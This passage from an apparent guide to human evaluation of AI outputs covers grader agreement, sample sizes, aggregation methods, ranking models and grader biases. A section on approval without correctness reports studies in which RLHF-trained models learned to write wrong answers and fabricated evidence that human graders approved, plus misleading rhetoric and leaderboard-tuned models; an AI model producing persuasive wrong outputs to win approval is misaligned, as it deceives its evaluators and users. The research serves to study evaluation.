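Graders often agree less on criteria that depend on judgement. In Caban's survey, Caban and three language models independently classified all 55 papers. Their alpha was 0.834 for identifying the agreement statistic a paper reported, which they could look up, but only 0.536 for judging whether the statistic suited the study.

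The next step is to compare individual graders. On "contains nothing false", Ann and Ben agree on 92% of the answers, but Carla agrees with Ann on only 58% and with Ben on 62%. Carla may have misunderstood the criterion, or she may know more chemistry than the other two, so the evaluator should find out why she disagrees before removing her grades.

Averages over groups of graders can hide such differences. *Interrater reliability in the assessment of physiotherapy students* reports an ICC of 0.559 between the average ratings of two groups of examiners, but ICCs from 0.011 to 0.755 for individual pairs. The interval for the lowest pair ran from −0.35 to 0.37, so a single low ICC may be partly due to chance.

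On "uses words a twelve-year-old knows", each of the three pairs of graders agrees on 72% of the answers, so no grader disagrees more than the others. The evaluator therefore looks at the 21 answers on which the graders split, and finds that 17 contain "molecule" or "density". The graders mostly disagree about whether a twelve-year-old knows those two words.

The evaluator can then ask the graders to write down their reasons before they discuss the answers. Each grader should quote the part of the answer that decided the grade and state how they understood the rule. The evaluator should check the quotations. When Caban asked the three language models to quote the sentence behind each classification, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. People can also invent a reason after they have chosen a grade.

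Together, the patterns and the reasons usually point to one of four causes.

| Cause | Typical pattern | What graders say when asked | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Scattered over answers and criteria | "I missed that sentence" | Correct the grade, and check for tiredness or haste |
| Vague instructions | Many splits on one criterion | They describe different rules | Rewrite the rule and test it on new answers |
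| Ambiguous items | Splits on the same few items, across criteria | They understood the question differently | Repair or remove the item |
| Real differences of view | Graders repeat their own grades but differ from each other | They agree on the facts and the rule, but value things differently | Keep the disagreement in the result |

Carla explains that she failed every answer that called ice "lighter" than water without saying "for the same volume". Ann and Ben had accepted this as a simplification. The instructions did not cover it, so the evaluator needs to add a rule. The dispute over "molecule", by contrast, is a question of fact that none of the three can settle, but the evaluator could ask some twelve-year-olds.

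Having graders judge some answers twice helps separate mistakes from real differences in judgment. Suppose two graders, Ann and Carla, agree on only 58% of answers. If Carla matches her own earlier grades 95% of the time, carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. If she matches them only 65% of the time, much of the disagreement is probably random.

Graders can also disagree because they chose different criteria. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, asked three people with experience of grading in business schools to write their own rubrics for answers to business cases. The three graders often gave the same answer different partial credit. They may have had different views about what a good answer contains, applied similar criteria differently, or both. Having them regrade the answers with one shared rubric would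 help distinguish these explanations. Only ten answers were graded by all three, so any agreement statistic is very uncertain.

### When near-perfect agreement is misleading

The easiest way to raise agreement is to drop the criteria that graders find difficult to judge. If the evaluator drops "contains nothing false" and "uses words a twelve-year-old knows", the graders' average agreement rises from 83% to 94%. But an explanation that is false or that a child can't understand could then get full marks.

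Dropping difficult answers has a similar effect. Mei and colleagues found that some papers keep only the samples on which all graders agree. Agreement on those samples is 100% by definition, and the evaluation loses the difficult cases, on which models are most likely to differ. An evaluator who drops answers or criteria should report the level of agreement before the removal, how many were removed, and why.

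A loose definition of a match can also inflate measured agreement. Tonmoy and colleagues note that if marks count as matching when they differ by no more than one, any two marks will match on a criterion worth one mark or less.

Graders can also agree often because they influence each other. Suppose two graders working independently would agree on 70% of answers, with chance agreement at 50%, so that kappa is 0.40. If the second grader can see the first one's grades and copies half of them, agreement rises to 85% and kappa to 0.70, even though only half of the second grader's grades are now independent judgements. Agreement rises for the same reason if graders discuss difficult answers before the evaluator measures it.

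Reviewers can learn an earlier grader's verdict even from the wording of their answer options. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's. To say that the model's work was better, reviewers had to choose an option that described this as disagreeing with the original grader. They chose it in 23% of ratings, and might have chosen it more often if they had not known the earlier result.

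The evaluator should record every grade before graders can see anyone else's. Patel and colleagues' grading software showed the automated rubric and score only after people had submitted their own. If graders later discuss their disagreements, the evaluator should keep both the original and revised grades and calculate agreement from the originals.

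## How many grades are needed and how to combine them

Suppose graders compare answers from two models and prefer model B's in 56 of 100 pairs. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven in about 27% of such studies, so the result could easily be luck. If graders preferred B's answers in 560 of 1,000 pairs, luck would be a very poor explanation, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one in 6,000 studies.

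### How many comparisons it takes to tell two models apart

Let $\delta$ be B's true margin over 50%, so a 56% win rate means $\delta = 0.06$. If the models were equally good, B's share of wins in $n$ comparisons would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator declares a difference only if B's share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%.

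A true margin of exactly that size isn't enough, because bad luck would hide it in half of all studies. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power), the margin has to be 1.28 standard deviations larger:

$$\delta = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28) \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{3.24^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses this formula to show that detecting a 56% win rate takes about 731 judgements. Halving the margin quadruples the required number.

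| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

These numbers count only decisive judgements, in which the grader preferred one answer. In the Chatbot Arena data that Lee analysed, the median tie rate was 11%, but it was 21% for closely matched models. At the higher rate, 731 decisive judgements require about 930 comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win for each model doesn't reduce that total.

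Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate the margin. The pilot in the 56% example had 50 judgements, so its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 judgements are enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to find. It is safer to calculate the number of judgements from a margin that would matter in practice. The pilot is still useful for estimating how often graders call a tie and how long they take.

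Lee found that many differences between models can be detected with few votes. The analysis covered 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive votes, from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. The median margin was 32 points, which would take 26 votes to detect. But six pairs had margins of 10 points or less, with a median of 7.2, and a typical one would need about 506 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, three of 15 pairs were this close and would typically need 1,878 votes.

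The evidence that fixed questions make differences between models easier to detect is mixed. Lee argues that they do, because results varied about 1.5 times as much between questions in Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. However, nearly every Arena question has only one vote per pair of models, so differences between voters look like differences between questions. The median margin was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in the Arena (32.1), although the two sets contain different pairs of models. In samples of 50 votes, differences did stand out more clearly on MT-Bench.

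Lee used existing votes to simulate finding the types of question that best separate the models and spending the rest of the budget on those. This didn't help in Chatbot Arena, and on MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Focusing on selected questions also changes what the study measures, since a model that is better on them may not be better overall.

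### Why an inconclusive result does not show equal quality

A study with 200 judgements has only about a 40% chance of detecting a 56% win rate, so most such studies would find no significant difference even though one model is better. If model B wins 104 of 200 comparisons against model A (52%), the 95% interval is about 45% to 59%. The models could be equally good, B could be clearly better, or A could be slightly better.

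To show that two models are about equally good, the evaluator first has to decide which win rates are close enough to 50% that the difference doesn't matter, for example 47% to 53%. The whole 95% confidence interval for the win rate then has to fall within that range. If model B wins 50.5% of 3,000 comparisons, the interval is about 48.7% to 52.3%, which is within that range.

An evaluator who can't collect that many comparisons can report the smallest effect the study could have detected. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, require this for every finding of "no evidence of an effect" in their protocol for testing whether models treat Iraqi social groups alike. For the study with 200 judgements, the smallest detectable effect would be a win rate of about 61%.

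### Why more items usually help more than more graders

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, which is not true when several people grade the same item. If a question happens to suit model B, for example, all three of its graders will probably prefer B, so the second and third grades add less information than grades on two new questions would.

The correction is the same as for participants recruited through friends. With $m$ grades per item and a correlation of $r$ between them, the evaluator has to multiply the number of grades by

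$$1 + (m-1)r$$

With three grades per item and a correlation of 0.4, this factor is 1.8. The 731 judgements become about 1,316, on 439 items.

| Graders per item | Items needed | Total grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 731 | 731 |
| 2 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 439 | 1,316 |
| 5 | 381 | 1,901 |
| 10 | 337 | 3,363 |

Even with unlimited graders, the evaluator would need about 293 items, because more graders can't make up for an unrepresentative choice of items.

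A large number of gradings can therefore be misleading. GDPval's 1,980 gradings per model cover only 220 tasks. If gradings of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 are worth about 580 independent gradings. Ignoring ties, that is enough to reliably distinguish a win rate of about 57% from 50%, but not one of 53%. The same adjustment applies to items written from a common template. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to use two pairs of prompts per template and assume a correlation of 0.3, so they count 100 pairs as about 77 independent pairs.

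Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used real grades to compare grading each document once with grading half as many documents twice. Three professional translators had marked errors in every translation of 181 documents. The translations came from 15 sources for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. The researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these grades. They measured how often all the pairs of systems that differed significantly in one study were in the same order in a second. For both languages, grading each document once gave more stable rankings.

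How translations were assigned to graders mattered even more. Having the same person grade every system's translation of a document made the English-to-German rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations freely. With free assignment, a system can do well because its translations happened to go to lenient graders.

These graders were professionals who knew the task well, so two grades per item may be more useful with less experienced graders. An evaluator who collects one grade per item can still measure agreement by having a second person grade a random sample of the items.

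### When more graders per item are worth it

More graders are worthwhile if the evaluator needs a trustworthy grade for each item, for example to build an answer key or decide which outputs to remove. They can also save money if items are expensive. If an item costs $C$ and a grade costs $c$, the cheapest number of graders per item is about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

Suppose a specialist charges $100 to write an item, each grade costs $10, and the correlation is 0.4. The best number of graders is then about four per item. Detecting a 56% win rate would cost about $56,000, compared with $80,000 with one grader per item.

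The choice also depends on the standard the model is compared with. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items if the standard is the graders' majority vote, and more graders, often more than ten per item, if it is the full range of opinion. This advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), based on subjective data such as ratings of offensive comments. For every dataset, 1,000 grades or fewer were enough to distinguish two simulated models on at least one measure.

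Those simulations treated the grades of different items as unrelated, but in practice the same person grades many items with the same habits. Suppose five graders rate every answer on a five-point scale, and their leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Leniency alone gives the overall average a typical error of 0.22 points, whether there are 50 items or 5,000. With fifty graders, the error would be 0.07. If the same people grade both models, leniency cancels out of the comparison, but a shared preference for long answers can still favor one model.

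In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues repeated the analysis with these habits included (*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*). They simulated one model that answered like the human graders and a worse one with 30% of its answers changed at random, and looked for the smallest number of grades needed to tell the two apart.

One measure was the difference between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of human grades. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of graders per item on this measure rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation kept the same graders for all items. The total stayed at 1,000 grades, so the best design went from 25 conversations to 10. With the same change, the best number of graders per item on a set of social media comments rose from 9 to 20, and the total doubled from 500 grades to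 1,000.

When the standard was the majority vote, the best number stayed at 40 for the conversations and one for the comments, although the comments needed five times as many grades in total. The 100 graders are the most that the researchers tested, so the true optimum could be higher. Ten conversations are too few for most evaluators to cover all the ways a chatbot can go wrong, so they would need more items than this result suggests.

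### Majority, average and adjudication

After collecting several grades for an item, the evaluator has to decide how to combine them.

| Method | Result for pass, pass, fail | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Pass | There is one right grade and graders are about equally good | A 2–1 vote looks the same as a 3–0 vote |
| Average | 67% pass | Comparing models over many items | Mistakes and unusually harsh graders affect it |
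| Adjudication | Whatever the adjudicator decides | Someone can check the facts and mistakes are costly | One person decides all the difficult cases |
| Weighting by accuracy | A probability that the answer should pass | Graders differ greatly in skill and each has graded many items | It can treat a minority view as a mistake |

When comparing models, averaging the grades usually preserves more information than taking a majority vote. If two of three graders pass every answer from one model and all three pass every answer from another, both models score 100% by majority vote, but their averages are 67% and 100%.

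Evaluators can adjust for harshness before averaging by subtracting each grader's mean from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies where different systems' translations of the same document were split among graders. If one grader received worse outputs than the others, the adjustment also removes part of a real difference in quality.

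With adjudication, two people grade every answer and a third settles the disagreements. If the third person is an ordinary grader who hasn't seen the other grades, the verdicts on pass/fail items are the same as with a majority of three, at a lower cost. If each grader independently misgrades 10% of answers, the first two disagree on 18%, so the evaluator pays for an average of 2.18 grades per answer instead of three.

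An expert adjudicator can be more accurate than a majority vote. In this example, a majority of three graders is wrong on 2.8% of answers. If two graders grade each answer and an adjudicator who is always right settles their disagreements, the error rate falls to 1%. These errors remain because both graders made the same mistake, so the adjudicator never saw the answers. The evaluator can estimate how common such errors are by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the answers on which the graders agreed.

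The rule for settling disagreements can change the result, as it did for the estimated error rate of Humanity's Last Exam, so evaluators need to choose the rule before they see its effect.

### Weighting graders by their accuracy

Suppose one grader, who is right 95% of the time, fails an answer. Two others, who are right 65% of the time, pass it. If passes and fails are equally likely beforehand and the graders make mistakes independently, the probability that the answer should fail is

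$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.35^2}{0.95 \times 0.35^2 + 0.05 \times 0.65^2} \approx 0.85$$

The accurate grader's fail outweighs the other two graders' passes, and it would take five graders like those two to outvote the accurate one. But if nine answers in ten deserve to pass, the same three grades give a probability of only 0.38 that this answer should fail. The evaluator therefore has to account for how often answers deserve each grade.

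This matters most when one grade is rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), Mechanical Turk workers marked which images contained a given thing, such as a lizard, and were wrong 13% of the time. If one image in a hundred contains a lizard, an image that one worker marks has only a 6% chance of containing one. Even if three workers independently mark it, the chance is only 75%.

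Oikarinen and colleagues compared averages, majority votes and probabilities calculated in this way. Assuming the same starting probability for every image worked about as well as a majority vote. Using an image recognition model's estimate as the starting probability cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy to about a fifth. The result then depends partly on the model's estimate, so it can't serve as an independent check on that model.

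To use such weights, the evaluator needs to know how accurate each grader is. Check items can provide an estimate, but there is also a way to do it without known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patient records. For grades, it works like this:

1. The evaluator takes the majority grade of each answer as a first guess at the right one.
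2. For each grader, the evaluator calculates how often they passed and failed the answers that should pass, and does the same for those that should fail. The evaluator also calculates how common each right grade is.
3. Using these rates, the evaluator calculates the probability that each answer should pass, as in the example above.
4. The evaluator repeats steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the results hardly change.
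5. Each answer gets its most probable grade, or the evaluator keeps the probability.

Suppose Dora is right 95% of the time, and Emil and Fay are each right 65% of the time, but the evaluator doesn't know this. They grade 400 answers, half of which should pass. All three agree on 163 answers. Dora disagrees with the other two on 55, and Emil and Fay each do so on 91.

Dora agrees with the majority vote 86% of the time, and the others each agree with it 77% of the time. If those figures are used as estimates of accuracy, she has only a 35% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her. That chance rises to 45% in the second round, 50% in the third and 52% in the fourth. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at the true accuracies of 95% for Dora and 65% for the others, and her chance of being right when the other two disagree with her reaches 85%. The final grades are then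 right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the majority vote.

The method can identify Dora as the best grader because she agrees with Emil and with Fay on 254 answers each, while Emil and Fay agree with each other on only 218. If they made mistakes independently and were as accurate as the majority vote suggests, they would agree more often.

As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the method assumes that graders behave the same way throughout and make their errors independently. If Emil and Fay shared a misconception, they would agree more often, and the method would wrongly treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy. It also assumes that every answer has one right grade, so it is better suited to grading whether an explanation is true than whether it is pleasant to read.

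Starting from the majority vote helps, but the calculation can still be slow. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) reports a dataset on which the grades were still changing after 100 rounds, while a simplified version of the method needed at most ten. Known answers make the starting point more reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, kept the labels of a trusted subset fixed and used that subset to make a first estimate of each worker's error rates.

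The method also needs enough grades from each person. Someone who gets eight of ten answers right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 97%. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which estimates each judge's reliability while ranking models, reports that adding judges improved the ranking when there were many comparisons in total, but could make it worse when there were few, because each judge then contributed too little.

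### Turning comparisons into a ranking

If graders compare more than two models, raw win rates can be unfair because some models face stronger opponents. Suppose X wins 60% of its comparisons, all against a strong model, and Y wins 75%, all against a weak one. If the strong model beats the weak one 90% of the time, X is probably much better than Y despite its lower win rate.

The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by giving every model a score $s$. The probability that graders prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

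$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A computer finds the scores that make the observed results most likely. The odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. X beats the strong model with odds of 1.5 to 1, and the strong model beats the weak one with odds of 9 to 1, so X should beat the weak model with odds of 13.5 to 1. Y beats the weak model with odds of 3 to 1, so X should beat Y with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two directly.

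A comparison can therefore change the scores of models that weren't part of it. In Goldberger and Rudi's example, A beats B and C beats D. If B then beats C, the scores of A and B go up, and those of C and D go down.

Anand and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the seven text-to-speech systems in their study. They converted the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS came first with 1,129 points, and Eleven Labs v3 was second with 1,056. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 73 points means listeners would prefer Gemini about 60% of the time.

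To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers randomly resampled the comparisons 500 times and recalculated the scores each time. They ranked one system above another only if its entire 95% interval was higher. This rule is cautious, because a difference can be statistically significant even if the two intervals overlap slightly. However, each listener made about 63 comparisons on average. If the votes from each listener had a correlation of just 0.05, intervals that treat all votes as independent would be about half as wide as they should be. Resampling listeners instead, and keeping each listener's votes together, avoids this problem.

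Anand and colleagues also tested how much data a stable ranking needs. They required an average rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results, where 1 means an identical order. Ranking seven systems took about 100 listeners, and ranking five took about 200. The threshold is harder to meet with five systems because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90, compared with 0.96 for seven. With 200 listeners, about 1,000 sentences were enough in both cases.

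A single score per model can also hide differences between kinds of items. Speech 2.8 HD ranked fifth overall but first on the stress-test sentences. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The evaluator can look for such problems by comparing each pair's predicted win rate with the actual one.

### Reporting the spread of opinion

A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of graders chose it. This matters especially for safety, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The DICES dataset was designed to record such disagreement. All 123 of its raters, chosen to be diverse, judged the same 350 conversations on 16 aspects of safety.

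A small panel would measure that disagreement poorly. If 30% of people consider a reply unsafe, a majority of a random panel of five will call it unsafe 16% of the time. The share of "unsafe" votes in such a panel has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a panel of 123.

Keeping the spread of grades also allows finer comparisons between models. Suppose 55% of people consider a reply unsafe, and two automated safety filters estimate that share at 60% and 90%. Both estimates match the majority view, but the first is off by 5 percentage points and the second by 35.

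The majority can also outvote the people a reply affects most. Suppose 100 people judge a joke about a religious minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. If 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 call the joke unsafe, only 24% of all the judges call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". An evaluator who reports the results for each group can see that 80% of the minority's members called the joke unsafe, compared with 10% of the other judges.

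But the spread reflects mistakes as well as differences of opinion. If graders gave the wrong response 13% of the time, as in the lizard study, about 16 of 123 people would call a harmless reply unsafe. At that error rate, if 24% of graders called a reply unsafe, only about 15% would actually think it was. Such errors could not explain why 16 of 20 members of one group objected, though.

A stronger objection to reporting the spread is that a company must either release a model or not, and Riley and colleagues note that such decisions shouldn't rest on unstable rankings. A company that reports the spread can still make this decision, but it has to choose a threshold. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, often without anyone considering whether that is sensible.

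The threshold can reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. If showing a reply to someone who finds it unsafe does four times as much harm as withholding it from someone who doesn't, withholding it is better when more than 20% of people find it unsafe. The company would then withhold the joke at 24%, but would show it at 15% unless it also had a rule to protect the minority. The company should set the threshold and any such rule before it sees the grades.

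## Errors that graders share

Suppose three graders each pass or fail 100 explanations of why ice floats. Twenty of the explanations contain an obvious falsehood, and another twenty say ice floats because of trapped air, which none of the graders knows is wrong. All three graders fail the obvious falsehoods and pass everything else. They agree on every explanation, so their kappa is 1, but a quarter of the 80 explanations they passed are false.

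Agreement statistics compare graders only with each other, so an evaluator needs some outputs whose correctness is known to detect shared errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with programming experience judge whether programs were correct. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the results of full tests. If equally accurate students made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two students' verdicts would be 0.49 squared, or 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.63, so the students were making many of the same mistakes.

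### Length, formatting and confidence

Graders tend to trust an answer that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers on Prolific marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
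|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers had the most. Even if everything they marked was a real error, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only some of the answers and may have been biased themselves.

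The usual quality checks did not reveal the problem. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to different questions. Workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. Their agreement on factual errors, measured by AC1, was a respectable 0.64. But they also marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, although answering a different question does not make an answer false. Their bad overall impression of these answers had affected their judgments of factual accuracy.

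Public leaderboards try to remove the influence of style statistically. In August 2024, the group behind Chatbot Arena added style to the Bradley-Terry model that it uses to rank models, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. For length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length and then rescaled. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much length sways voters, and was 0.267. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual, then when two equally good models differ in length by that much, the longer answer wins 57% of the time. When the group also adjusted for formatting, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headings and bold text were much smaller, at 0.019 to 0.031. Adjusting for all four moved Grok-2-mini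 from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. If a model's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the formula treats part of the model's advantage as style. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. It hopes to run randomised trials. An evaluator can run a small trial by having an editor write a short and a long version of each answer with the same facts, then showing each grader one version at random.

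The effects of style also vary between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped adjusting its ranking of search systems for style, because voters responded to style differently in search. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for votes cast during ordinary chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

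Citations can sway voters, as a confident tone can. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on answers from search systems, found that citations irrelevant to the claim helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) likewise found that voters on literature reviews consistently favored answers with more citations, even when those answers barely discussed the works cited.

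Other voters are more discerning. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred citations that support the text, and that length had a coefficient of only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can easily spot such a mismatch, but they have to open a source to check that it supports a claim.

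### Too little time to check

Hosking and colleagues told their workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers had little time to do so. They were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In the experiment on tone, workers had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, which left about 12 seconds per judgement, including the time to read the answers. This may help explain why tone mattered so much.

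In a reading task, Wen and colleagues gave graders three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so graders had time to read about a fifth of one. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would produce wrong verdicts 50% of the time, and 41% to 43% of the graders' verdicts were wrong. The graders were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. The answer key came from people who had no time limit.

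When all graders have too little time, they are likely to make the same mistakes because they rely on the same cues. More time won't help graders who lack the knowledge to recognise an error, unless they can look up what they need to know.

### Approval without correctness

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to score highly on the reward model. If people favour wrong answers that look correct, the language model can learn to produce them.

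Wen and colleagues looked for this effect by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after such training, without telling them which were which. In the reading task, 35 graders judged the model's answers and the arguments it gave for them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
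|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating people's verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, imitating Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The students were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

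Later work casts doubt on how much ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage, so it could not reward correct answers. The training software had also cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training on Chatbot Arena preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

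Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong the effect is in practice. Their criticism does not affect the finding that human graders approved up to 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs, which holds however the models came to produce them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. RLHF also made several kinds of misleading language more common, including empty rhetoric and statements that are true but give a false impression.

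A leaderboard that ranks models by votes gives developers a similar incentive. In April 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters, according to a statement from the site quoted by Willison (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview, also quoted by Willison, that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

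### Research ideas before and after execution

A grader who judges a plan can't check whether it works, because nobody has tried it. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether such ideas also lead to better research:

1. They took ideas from the earlier study on seven topics in language technology, all of them about new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written some, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others.
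2. They recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each person chose preferred topics and then received an idea on one of them at random, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.
3. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method.
4. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. They carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each.
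5. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. A review took 52 minutes on average.

The table compares the scores with those the same ideas had received as proposals, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
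| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria. After execution, they scored lower than the human ideas on all four, and their scores had fallen significantly more. The evidence that the human ideas were better is weaker. The differences after execution are significant on most criteria if all 181 reviews count as independent, but reviews of the same project are related. With one average score per idea, none of these differences is significant.

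Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and for the quality of the code. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six AI projects they replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving out these projects did not change the conclusions. Participants spent longer on the human ideas, 113 hours on average compared with 94, which may have favoured those ideas.

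The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. People who judged proposals often assumed the method would work, and some said their score depended on that assumption. People who judged the finished projects could see the results, and noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, weak measurements and high computing costs. One AI proposal impressed a reviewer with its plan to consult native speakers of several languages. The participant who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation.

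A score for a proposal's effectiveness is therefore a forecast, and evaluators should report it as one. In this study, the forecasts were poor even within each group, since scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting once somebody had tried them. Noise may explain some of the weak correlation, because each idea had only a few reviewers.

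The study covers small projects in one field and ideas from a 2024 model, so newer models or other kinds of research could give different results. The scores given after execution are still opinions, though better informed than those given before it.

The study paid each participant $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and paid $50 for each review, so carrying out an idea cost about $2,900 before computing costs. An evaluator with 200 proposals could carry out 30 of them for about $86,000. The evaluator should choose the 30 at random within each group. If they choose the proposals with the highest scores, the scores will tend to fall once the ideas are carried out, even if reviewers have no bias, because luck raised some of the highest scores.

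### Outputs beyond the grader's competence

Even specialists may be unable to check a mathematical proof. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that when an argument spans hundreds of papers and several fields, perhaps only a few experts in the world can follow the details. An error in an important proof can then spread to later work that relies on it.

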